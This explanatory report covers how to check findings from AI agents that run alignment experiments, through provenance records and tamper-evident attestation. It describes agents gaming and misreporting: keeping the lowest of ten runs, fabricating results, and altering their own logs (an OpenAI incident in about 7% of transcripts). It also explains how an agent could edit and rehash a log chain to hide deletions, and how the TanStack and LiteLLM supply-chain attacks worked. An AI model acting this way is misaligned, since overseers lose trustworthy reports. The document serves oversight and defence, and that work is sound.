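# Overseeing AI agents that carry out alignment research experiments

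## How AI agents run alignment experiments and where integrity is at risk

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers change something about a model, usually its training, and measure whether a behaviour such as lying to users becomes more or less common. Until recently people did most of this work themselves, but by late 2026 AI agents did a large part of it. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files and launching experiments. The people who rely on an agent's findings may never look at the code or output files behind them, so they need another way to judge whether a finding has integrity. A finding has integrity if the reported number comes from the experiment that the report describes and the report omits nothing that would change a reader's view of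 it.

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides alignment work into three types. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. Designing metrics and benchmarks counts as conceptual research, although Cotton-Barratt grants that in current practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. Cotton-Barratt separates empirical from conceptual research because automation will probably reach them at different times. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as research on making models more capable, which AI companies are automating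 anyway, whereas conceptual work gives an agent no clear signal of progress. Integrity is mainly a problem in empirical research, where people choose a measure and an agent reports a number.

### From question to report

Suppose a team has a language model that gives deceptive answers to 30% of a fixed set of 5,000 prompts. Each prompt describes a situation in which an honest answer would be awkward, such as having to admit that a task has failed. Someone on the team proposes a new training method and asks an agent to test whether it lowers the rate. Hours later, the agent reports that the method lowers it from 30% to 28%.

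The agent first writes or adapts the code that trains the model. It saves the code as a commit, a snapshot of all the files in a version-control system such as Git, with an identifier that lets anyone retrieve that exact version. It puts settings such as the number of training steps into a configuration file. It also picks a seed, the number that initializes the program's random number generator and so determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Then it launches a run, which is one execution of an experiment with a given code version, configuration, data and seed. During the run, the program writes a log, a file of time-stamped entries that cover progress, warnings and crashes. The run ends by producing the trained model's weights.

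The trained model now answers the 5,000 prompts, and a scorer turns the answers into a rate. A scorer can be an ordinary program, another AI model or, as here, a combination of the two. A second language model labels each answer deceptive or honest, and a short script tallies the labels. The script counts 1,500 deceptive answers after ordinary training and 1,400 after the new method. The agent enters the two rates in a results table and writes a short report. The code, data, weights, logs, answers and table are all artifacts, meaning files that a run uses or produces, and someone who reads only the report sees very few of them.

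The finding rests on a difference of 100 answers, which is small compared with the noise. Training the same model by the same method with a different seed gives a slightly different deception rate. Suppose that repeated runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two thirds of them land within a point of the average. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. If the variation follows a bell curve and the new method has no effect, comparing one run of each method will still show the new one ahead by two points or more about 8% of the time. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages drops to about 0.6 points, and the chance of so large a gap drops to less than one in a thousand. A reader therefore can't tell whether "Deception fell from 30% to 28%"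 is weak or strong evidence without knowing how many runs it is based on.

### How much of the work agents do

Published figures on delegation mostly describe AI development as a whole, of which alignment research is a small part. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures appear in the company's amended share-offering documents, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026).

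More code does not mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used standard economic models to estimate how much coding agents alone raise a researcher's total output. The estimate started from an earlier and smaller figure, an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day. In every model, output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

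Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% half a year earlier. Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), also reported that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the company's research work, and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were active on the main internal platform at any one time. The closest figure for alignment is the share of computing power used for safety work. In a sample week in July, this was about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the part used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

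Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures do not include the rate at which agents report wrong findings.

Outside assessors have had some access, but they can share only part of what they see. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's findings that capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI probably explains most of the pace the company now sustains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted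 most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers.

People still make some of the decisions when agents do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, most of them presumably unrelated to alignment, and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. This division gives less protection than it may seem to, because researchers choose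 which results to pursue from a table that an agent compiled, and the agent's decisions about how to count an unreadable label or which runs to keep on disk can affect what that table shows.

### Three delegated jobs

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. Research code accumulates duplicated functions and abandoned options, and cleaning it up is an obvious job for an agent. In the example, suppose the labelling model returns garbled text for 100 of the 5,000 answers. The original script counts any label it cannot read as deceptive, but after an agent reorganises the script, it counts those labels as honest. The agent measured the 30% before the change and the 28% after it. Even if the two models behave identically, the table will show 1,500 deceptive answers for one and 1,400 for the other. The program runs without errors, and the tests pass if none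 of them includes a garbled label.

The agent can remove the spurious gap by scoring both models again with the same commit of the scorer, although both rates may still be wrong. But somebody has to know that the scorer changed between the two measurements, and results tables do not normally record this. The same kind of mistake can also hide a real improvement, which is harder to notice because few people investigate a method that seems not to work.

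Pruning means deleting, excluding or condensing runs and results. Some of it is unavoidable because runs crash, saved weights fill up disks, and four hundred log files are too many to read. Pruning becomes risky when the agent chooses what to keep after seeing the scores. Suppose the new method does nothing, so its runs average 30% like the old ones, and an agent trains the model ten times and keeps the run with the lowest rate. The chance that at least one of the ten comes out at 28% or below is about 21%. With thirty runs it is about 50%. A real run of the stated code produced the number in the table, but the number is misleading without the other runs, which would show an average close to 30%. Presenting chosen results without disclosing how many were tried or how they were chosen is called selective reporting. Human researchers do it too, but a person who has to set up each run by hand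 has fewer to choose from.

A more defensible rule can have the same effect. An agent might exclude runs in which training looked unstable, which is reasonable if it defined "unstable" beforehand and applied that definition to both methods. But if it drops two unstable runs of the new method and never checks the old one for them, the comparison is biased, and nobody can work out by how much once the agent has deleted the excluded runs.

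The remaining job is review by an audit agent, an AI agent that inspects the records of another agent's research. Its approval affects how far people rely on the 28% figure. Suppose the audit agent receives the report, the table and the final version of the code, but not the old version of the scorer or the nine other runs. It divides 1,400 by 5,000, gets 28%, and correctly finds no errors in the script. A reviewer can check only what the earlier steps kept, so careless refactoring and pruning weaken the review as well as the result. The approval may then make things worse, because a team that would have looked more closely at an unreviewed result now has a reason not to.

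Review can also introduce bias. If the audit agent objects that a 30% baseline looks too high, and the first agent keeps adjusting the baseline until the objections stop, the final comparison depends on what the audit agent expected. An audit agent may also reject a sound experiment, and the team then loses a true finding.

Controls companies built for other purposes may not catch any of this. Anthropic screens every action on the internal platform before an agent takes it, and in August the screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Reuters. But no single action in the cases above would look improper, because editing a scorer, deleting old runs and filling in a table are ordinary parts of a research agent's work.

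### Error, carelessness and deception

An agent can report the same wrong number for different reasons. It makes an honest error if it misunderstands how the old script treated garbled labels and accurately reports what the new script printed. It is careless if it describes the result as an average over five seeds without checking that all five runs finished, when two had crashed. It is deliberately deceptive if it keeps only the lowest of ten runs to get the method accepted, or if it reports a result that no run produced (fabrication).

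From outside, these are often hard to tell apart. An agent's explanation of what it did is one more piece of text from the same source, and it may be wrong even when nothing in it is meant to mislead. It helps, then, that many useful checks do not depend on motive at all. A person or a separate program can:

- run the old and the new scorer on the same saved answers and compare the labels;
- recompute the reported rate from the 5,000 answers;
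- compare the number of runs in the report with the number that the computing cluster started;
- execute the same code on the same data again, which is called a rerun;
- try the trained model on a held-out test, that is, on data or tasks that the agent never had access to.

A discrepancy counts against the finding whatever caused it. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had copies of Claude look for better ways to train a strong model under a weak "teacher" model. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the strong model give that answer without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified the entry because it bypassed the teacher, and they did not need to determine whether the agent was cheating or had misunderstood the task.

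An agent's motive affects which records a check can rely on. An agent that miscounts garbled labels has no reason to alter the cluster's list of runs, so the list will probably expose the mistake even if the agent could edit it, but an agent trying to conceal nine runs might edit the list. These checks therefore hold up against deception only if the agent cannot write to the files they use. Questioning the agent or reading the reasoning it recorded as it worked can reveal honest mistakes quickly, but these methods are even less reliable because a deceptive agent controls much of what it says and writes.

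Once a check has failed, the agent's motive matters again. If the cause was a misread label, the team can correct the scorer and rescore the saved answers. But if the agent fabricated a result, the team has to recheck the agent's other experiments, including those that looked fine.

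## Provenance: recording how a result was produced

Checking an agent's finding requires information that is not in a results table. To rescore the answers behind the 28% figure, a person has to know which file contains them and which two versions of the scorer to compare. A provenance record keeps that information. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has published a general model for such records. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that took part in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. For a research agent's work, that means recording which inputs, steps and actors produced an artifact.

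### Logs, version control and plans

Most research teams already keep records that overlap with provenance, such as logs, but the order of events in a log does not show which steps depended on which. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may reuse a file it made many steps earlier, while two neighbouring actions may be unrelated. A log of the deception experiment might show that the agent trained a model at 14:02, edited the scorer at 15:10 and wrote down 28% at 15:40, without showing which model the scorer had scored.

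Version control alone does not record which commit produced a given number, and teams usually keep large files such as weights out of it. Documentation describes how somebody meant the experiment to work, which may differ from what ran. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an image's size as an example of a fact about a file that is not provenance.

A result is reproducible if somebody else can obtain it again. Even with a complete record, a team may be unable to repeat a run because the provider has withdrawn the labelling model. A script may also print 28% every time although nobody knows where its input file came from. In practice, poor records often prevent reproduction. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Samuel and Mietchen of published biomedical notebooks, which are files that combine code with its output. Of 10,388 notebooks whose declared software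 would install, 1,203 ran without error and 879 gave the original result. The most common cause of failure was software libraries that were missing or would not load.

Provenance can cover plans as well as events. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, distinguish prospective provenance, which describes the planned steps, from retrospective provenance, which records what actually ran. If the plan calls for five seeds per method but the execution record contains five finished runs of the old method and only three of the new, somebody has to account for the two missing runs. However, an agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so the plan may be little more than its instructions and a to-do list that it keeps rewriting. PROV can record the history of the plan itself, which lets a reader see whether the agent changed the plan to three seeds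 before or after two runs crashed.

### The PROV model

PROV describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as training does. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. A person, an organisation or a piece of software can be an agent in this sense, so PROV would treat both the AI agent and the researcher who gave it the task as agents. Four relations do most of the work:

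| Relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity to an entity it took as input | The labelling step used the saved answers |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to the activity that produced it | The weights wasGeneratedBy the training run |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity to an earlier entity that affected it | The rate wasDerivedFrom the labels |
| wasAssociatedWith | an activity to an agent responsible for it | The training run wasAssociatedWith the research agent |

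The arrows in a PROV graph point from later to earlier. Starting at the table cell that contains 28%, a reader who follows them passes through these steps:

1. The cell wasGeneratedBy the writing of the table, which used a file containing the rate.
2. The rate wasGeneratedBy the tally, which used the 5,000 labels and one commit of the tally script.
3. The labels wasGeneratedBy the labelling step, which used the 5,000 answers, the labelling model and its instructions.
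4. The answers wasGeneratedBy the trained model's test, which used the prompt set and the trained weights.
5. The weights wasGeneratedBy the training run, which used the original model, the training data, a commit of the training code, the configuration and the seed.

All five activities wasAssociatedWith the research agent, and a further PROV relation, actedOnBehalfOf, connects that agent to the person who set the task.

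The chain behind the 30% cell has the same structure and leads to the same prompt set. It should also lead to the same version of the tally script, but because the agent refactored the script, one chain leads to the old commit and the other to the new one. Anyone who compares the chains can see, without reading the code, that the script changed. This works only if the record treats each version as a separate entity, as W3C's primer does with successive versions of a web page. If both chains end at "score.py", comparing them won't reveal the change. Recording software therefore often identifies a file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does.

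The same graph helps trace the effects of a faulty input. Suppose the team discovers corrupted examples in a training file that only the new method used. A program can start at that file and follow the arrows in reverse, collecting every activity that used it, every entity those activities generated, and so on. It will reach the new method's weights, answers, labels and rate, the 28% cell, and any later experiment that started from the same weights, but not the 30% cell. A fault in the prompt set would affect both cells.

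The search can return results that the fault did not affect. W3C's standard gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The act of painting used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the training program might open the corrupted file but be configured to draw no examples from it. A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, so some of the results that the search lists for rechecking will be sound. Missing links are a worse problem, because if a program read the file and the recording software did not record it, the search will miss a result that the fault affected.

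### What scientific workflows added

Scientific workflow systems run a series of computational steps and manage the dependencies between them. PROV is deliberately general, and people who build these systems have added more specific vocabulary and formats. ProvONE adds workflow terms to PROV, so a record can link each execution to the planned step it carried out. Workflow Run RO-Crate packages a run's provenance with its inputs, outputs and code, and several workflow systems support it (Alnasir, 2026, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*). A team could send such a package to an outside reviewer who has no access to its computers.

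Machine learning teams are more likely to use an experiment tracker such as MLflow, which stores the parameters, metrics and files of each run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, explains that trackers capture single runs, whereas provenance graphs capture how runs, datasets and intermediate products relate. A tracker could show that the agent trained ten models and what rate each achieved, but it would not show which model supplied the number in the table unless somebody recorded the connection.

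### What agents require

When an agent does the work, the record also has to cover which model it ran on, what prompt it received, which tools it called and why it took each step. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends PROV to include most of this. It treats an AI agent as a subtype of PROV's agent, and each tool execution or language model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its provider, name and settings, and generates a response. If a tool relied on that response, the graph connects them. A reader can then trace an output back through the agent's decision to the prompt and the data behind it.

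PROV-AGENT is built on Flowcept, an open-source system that collects provenance while programs run. A programmer marks a function, and Flowcept saves its inputs, outputs and timing whenever it runs. Flowcept can also monitor existing services, including experiment trackers, without changes to the code. The other 2025 paper by Souza and colleagues includes a sample record from a chemistry workflow. It contains identifiers for the task and the workflow, the values the task used and generated, its start and end times, the machine, the processor load and whether the task finished. PROV-AGENT adds a marker for agent tools and a wrapper that saves each prompt and response.

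Souza and colleagues tried PROV-AGENT on a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A metal 3D printer builds a part layer by layer, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose the control settings for each layer. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision can lead to others. The researchers described five queries, including one that finds the prompt and response behind a surprising decision and one that traces faulty data to its source and to everything it affected. These queries demonstrate what the graph can answer, but the researchers did not measure how often its links were complete or correct, or how much the recording slowed the work. The prototype's record of the agent contains only its identifier and name. It omits the version of the agent's tools, although PROV-AGENT's data model has a field for it. In the deception experiment, that field might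 be the only sign of a changed scorer.

A list of an agent's actions does not explain why the agent took them. In a review published in September 2026, Alnasir argues that when a model's output determines what a workflow does next, the record should include decision provenance. This would include the model and its version, its settings, its exact input and how software prepared that input, any estimate of uncertainty, the rule for turning the output into a choice, and the action that followed. The term is older, and *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) cites work on it by Singh and colleagues from 2019. Alnasir did not build or test a system. The proposal is also meant for a wider range of models than PROV-AGENT is, including classifiers that have no prompts or conversations to save.

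If the agent does ten runs and reports only the lowest rate, a good execution record still contains all ten. Decision provenance would also show that the agent had read all ten rates before choosing one, and would include the rule it gave for choosing. The record should also list the options the agent rejected, to expose selective reporting.

Decisions also matter when data is faulty, because correcting the data does not undo them. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that relied on numbers corrupted by defective processors in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*. In one experiment, an agent used predicted scores to decide which drug compounds to test for a heart-safety risk, and the corrupted scores changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it corrected none of them. Restoring the agent to its state before it read the file, and supplying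 verified scores, corrected all 39. This case is biomedical, but an alignment agent's later choices also depend on what it has read. If it abandoned a training method because of a faulty rate, correcting the rate in the table would not make it run the experiments it skipped.

### A minimum record for one run

No standard prescribes what to keep for an alignment experiment. Taken together, the requirements above suggest that the record of a single run in the deception experiment should contain at least:

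- an identifier, the start and end times, the machine, and the outcome, even if the run crashed;
- the commits of the training code and the scorer, and any edits the agent had not committed;
- the configuration, the seed and the versions of the software libraries;
- fingerprints of the prompt set, training data, original weights, trained weights, answers and labels;
- the name and version of every model the run called, including the labelling model, with the prompts, settings and responses;
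- the agent that launched the run, its model version and instructions, and the person it acted for;
- the decisions to launch the run and to keep or discard its result, each with the options, the information the agent had read and the reason it gave.

If the agent writes this record, the record repeats the agent's mistakes. In K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, the surrounding application instead records which files each of the agent's actions read or changed. It labels a link between an action and a file "observed" if it detected the link directly, "inferred" if another action could have caused the change, and "declared" if the model's statement is the only evidence. The agent has no dedicated tool for writing to this log, but it can run commands with the user's permissions, so it could presumably still alter the file. Preventing that requires signing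 the log or storing it where the agent can't access it.

Even software built to record provenance leaves gaps. Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK, acknowledge that its log does not capture seeds or software versions. They compared it with Claude Science on 20 research tasks, running the same model in both. All 20 K-Dense BYOK outputs included a description of the software environment, but the agent had written those files itself. The Claude Science outputs included none, although Anthropic's documentation describes such a record inside the application. Whether a reviewer receives a usable record therefore depends partly on the software around the model and what it exports.

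### Hard cases

When a person or an agent types a number such as 28% into a report by hand, the provenance graph ends at the results file and doesn't connect to the number in the report. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) examined hand-recorded numbers in a materials laboratory. It compared 26 stored values from six studies with the instrument files attached to the same study. Thirteen matched, four differed, and nine had no counterpart in what the software could extract from the files. For one hardness value, the notebook contained 14.1 and the file gave 8.97. Nobody could tell from the database whether the file, the extraction software or the selection of measurements had changed.

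Their remedy was to attach a source to each number, either the file and the version of the program that read it or the formula and its inputs. The notebook can then extract the number again and flag any change. If somebody edits the number by hand, its source changes to "manual". In two new studies recorded by AI agents, all 46 stored values passed this check. The source also has to include choices made during analysis. For example, one coating's measured thickness ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres depending on which areas of the surface the analyst compared. The rule for garbled labels is another such choice. For the report on deception, the writing software could insert the rate from the results file, so nobody has to type it. Matching typed numbers to runs afterwards is harder and needs separate checks.

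Suppose a second agent reads ten run logs and writes "the new method reliably lowers deception". PROV can record that the summary derives from the logs, but the summary may still be wrong. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that influenced a conclusion from evidence that supports it. In an example from Yi and colleagues, an agent had to judge a claim about how a protein becomes active in dying neurons. It cited one sentence when given the correct search scores and another when given corrupted scores. Its verdict was correct both times, but neither sentence supported the claim. A perfect record would have connected each verdict to a real sentence the agent had read, but someone would still have to read that sentence to check whether it supported the claim.

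Handing work to another agent can also weaken the record. K-Dense BYOK reconstructs a sub-agent's work afterwards from the sub-agent's own record, and it does not follow the work if the sub-agent delegates again. A summary can also go out of date if the main agent later regenerates the results table, because the numbers change while the file name stays the same. The application compares versions and marks the summary's reference to the table as stale.

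The labelling model may run on a provider's servers, and the provider may update it without changing its name. The record then contains one entity for what were two different models, and the team cannot fingerprint the weights to tell them apart because it does not have them. Version information is sometimes missing too. In their comparison, Brueckner and colleagues used one hosted platform that shows no version number and does not name the model behind the setting they chose. They also did not record which versions of Claude Science and their own software they ran.

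A team can have the labelling model label a fixed set of control answers with every batch and look for shifts in the labels. This check needs several repeats, because identical requests can give different results even at settings meant to remove randomness, as Yi and colleagues observed. It will still miss small changes. The whole effect in the deception experiment is 2% of the labels, which would be about four answers in a control set of 200. It is safer to save the answers from both trained models and have the labelling model label them together, in mixed order. If the labelling model has changed since the last project, both rates may be wrong, but the comparison between them is fair.

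An agent's stated reason for a decision may not be the real cause. For example, an agent might write that it dropped a run because training was unstable, when it might have kept the run if the deception rate had been lower. PROV-AGENT would save the explanation as written, and one of its example queries consults the model's response to find "the reasoning behind the decision". But a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, as Brueckner and colleagues note, citing earlier studies. The record should therefore present the explanation as something the agent declared.

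The rest of the graph can help test the agent's stated reason for excluding a run. Under PROV's definitions, an entity cannot have affected an activity that had not yet begun to use it. If the agent excluded the run before anyone had scored it, the score was not the reason. If the agent had already read the score, its explanation may be true, but the record cannot confirm it. The team can apply the same test of instability to the runs the agent kept. The team can also restore the agent to its state before the decision, hide the scores, and see whether it still drops the run, repeating this several times to allow for chance. This requires saving everything the agent could see, which takes far more space than a one-line reason.

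### How much detail to keep

A complete record of an agent's work is often affordable to store but too long to read in full. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a session in which AI agents planned and ran measurements in an automated laboratory. The session lasted 2 hours and 38 minutes and cost $15.45, and the system recorded all 148 model calls and 214 tool calls. The models took in 7.75 million tokens (the word fragments they process) and produced 97,000. At three quarters of a word per token, the output alone is about 73,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost five hours to read it, nearly twice as long as the session.

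According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), Luo and colleagues found that failures in AI scientist systems were often hard to detect from the finished manuscript, and that complete traces and code made auditing substantially more effective. For a dataset that the team will preserve anyway, the record needs only a fingerprint and a location, not another copy. Some recording software cannot fingerprint very large files. K-Dense BYOK, for example, does not fingerprint files over 512 MB, and the weights of a model with a billion parameters take up about 2 GB at two bytes per parameter. An alignment team would have to compute the fingerprints of such files separately.

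Information that nobody can reconstruct later should take priority, and much of it takes little storage. Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, tried to recover the history of a microscope from about 118,000 saved events. They could link only about a fifth of the records to a particular material, because the rest contained nothing that identified one. They also could not tell whether a person, a script or an AI agent had been in control. In an alignment experiment, the seed, the model version and the reason for excluding a run are just as easy to lose. Trained weights take a lot of storage, but a team with the code, data, configuration and seed can usually train a similar model again if it can afford the compute.

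Software can reduce the reading by turning an agent's log into a provenance graph after the fact, and Wu and colleagues have built a prototype that does this. The prototype separates links based on exact matches, such as a file name that appears in two actions, from links that a language model inferred. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten logs by hand but have not yet reported a full evaluation. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance. Until one exists, a team that relies on a reconstructed graph for an important result should trace the chain behind that result by hand.

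## Attestation: making the record hard to alter

Anyone who can edit a provenance record can make it agree with a false report. If the agent in the deception experiment can write to the folder that holds its run log, it can delete nine of the ten entries. The remaining entry will match the results table, and a provenance graph drawn from the edited log will show no gap. Teams usually monitor an agent by adding recording code to the agent itself, to the software that runs it or to a proxy that its operator controls. *Notarized Agents* (2026) objects that the code that misbehaves may then also write the trace. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents altered small parts of their own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

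Software developers have worked on a similar problem for longer. Most people install programs that somebody else built from source code, and they cannot tell from the finished file who built the program or what source code they used. The route from source code to installed program is called the software supply chain. The tools that protect it rely on attestations, which are signed statements that a named party performed a particular step on specified inputs and got specified outputs. The evidence for these tools comes from software security and machine learning prototypes, not from alignment research.

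### Hash chains

The hashes that identify files in a provenance record can also reveal tampering. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash when the hash comes from a cryptographic function such as SHA-256. A team that notes the scorer's hash before an experiment can therefore detect any later edit by computing the hash again. Separate hashes do not reveal whether someone has removed a whole record, so the records need to be linked.

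In a hash chain, each hash covers both a record and the hash before it. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a chain holds one record for each of the ten runs of the new method, and the agent changes the rate in the fourth record from 31% to 29%. The hash of the edited record no longer equals the stored h₄. Because h₄ went into h₅, h₅ into h₆ and so on, anyone who recomputes the chain from the beginning gets a different value for every hash from h₄ to h₁₀. Deleting the fourth record also breaks the chain, because h₅ does not follow from h₃.

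An agent that can write to the whole file can repair the break. It can edit the fourth record and recompute seven hashes in a fraction of a second, which makes the chain consistent again. It can also delete the last three records, leaving h₇ as the latest hash, without recomputing anything. A copy of h₁₀ stored where the agent cannot write exposes both changes. The copy takes up 32 bytes and does not disclose the records, so the team can give it to an outside reviewer or publish it. But if the team copies the latest hash only once an hour, the agent can still rewrite any records added since the last copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies this method to the actions of AI agents, keeping a local hash chain and periodically copying its state to a blockchain.

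Git histories work similarly. As SLSA's *Source* explains, each commit's identifier depends on the commits before it, so removing one changes the identifiers of all the later ones. Git still accepts a rewritten history if a user forces it to, so the server hosting the code has to forbid this.

An unbroken chain shows that nobody changed the records after they were written, but the writer may have left something out or made something up. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls these two properties integrity and completeness, and points out that people offer signed logs as audit trails although signing secures only integrity. *Hearsay* (2026) tested what a separate record adds. An agent's log normally comes from its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The researchers assumed that the harness might omit, invent or alter entries, so they placed a second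 recorder outside it that captured every request to the model and every reply. They stored these records in a hash-chained ledger and had a public service timestamp its latest row. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Material found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's log, and material found only in the harness's log had been fabricated or rewritten.

A hash chain over the harness's own log would not reveal an entry that was false when written, because the harness can chain a false entry as correctly as a true one. The automatic comparison also matters, since *Hearsay* found that readers who were only given the ledger answered questions no better than readers without it.

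### Signatures, steps and build platforms

A hash identifies a file, and a digital signature shows which person or program vouched for it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. But a thief who obtains the private key can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by letting people or programs log in with an existing account to get a certificate that expires within minutes. It also records each signature in a public log that only accepts additions, so account owners can check for signatures they did not make.

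Someone also has to define which signatures a finding needs. The in-toto framework does this with a layout, signed by the project owner, that lists the steps in order and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step produces a signed "link" file that records the command and the files involved. A verifier checks that an authorised party signed each link and that the files leaving one step are the same files entering the next. A layout for the deception experiment might assign training to the computing cluster, and labelling and tallying to a separate scoring service. Verification would then fail if the agent tallied the labels itself, even if the count were right.

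SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on such records. The current version, 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), has one track for building software and another for managing source code. According to SLSA's *Build*, the first build level requires only that provenance exists, and forging it is trivial. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance. At level 3, the platform must also prevent runs from influencing one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to user-defined steps. A log that a research agent writes about its own experiment would reach level 1 at best.

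The source track has four levels. A team reaches the first by using version control and the second by preserving the full history with evidence of who changed what. The third level requires the hosting system to enforce the organisation's rules continuously, and the fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

Reproducible builds let others check a program without relying on the builder's account of how it was made. A build is reproducible if the same source code and instructions always produce the same file, down to the last bit. Someone else can then build the program on other machines and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, something other than the stated source affected at least one of the builds.

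### The TanStack compromise

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project that publishes libraries for web developers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The attackers proposed a code change from their own copy of the project, and a misconfigured automatic check ran the code with the project's privileges before anyone had accepted it. The code planted altered files in a cache that the release process also used. The next release loaded those files, which took the temporary credential for publishing packages and used it to publish the malicious versions. These had valid attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and build platform.

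| Control | Would it have stopped or exposed the malicious packages? |
|---|---|
| A list of expected hashes, kept by the user | Only for users who had already fixed an earlier version |
| Signatures and Sigstore's log | No, because the attackers signed with the project's real identity |
| An in-toto layout | Only if it required a separately signed record of a passed test |
| SLSA Build level 2 | No, because the packages met it |
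| SLSA Build level 3 | Yes, by isolating the cache and protecting the signing identity |
| Two-person code review | No, because the malicious code came from the cache, not from an approved change |
| An independent rebuild | Yes, if the build was reproducible, because the files would have differed |

The answers on signatures, build levels and rebuilding come from SLSA's analysis, and the others follow from how the attack unfolded. The SLSA project has an interest in concluding that its highest build level would have worked. But the published requirements for that level do forbid one build from planting false entries in another's cache, so the conclusion does not depend on hindsight.

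Several reports described the packages as having level 3 attestations, but the platform that issued the attestations met only level 2. A valid signature did not show how well the platform had isolated its runs, so users had to find that out separately. A much simpler check, an alert for any package published by a failed run, would have exposed the attack within minutes, because both release runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". An alignment team could use the same kind of alert for any reported result whose run the cluster lists as crashed.

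Attestations would have been more useful in an attack two months earlier on LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models that an alignment team might well use in a labelling step. The attackers had obtained a token for uploading packages to PyPI, the main index of Python software, and used it to upload versions that stole passwords and keys. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* uses the attack to show the risk of distributing a package that does not match its source code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them, and estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Attestations let users notice a release that did not come from the project's usual workflow, and the attackers could not have faked an attestation with the upload token alone.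 Fixing the versions and hashes of all libraries protects an experiment against this attack and makes the run easier to repeat.

### Applying these controls to the deception experiment

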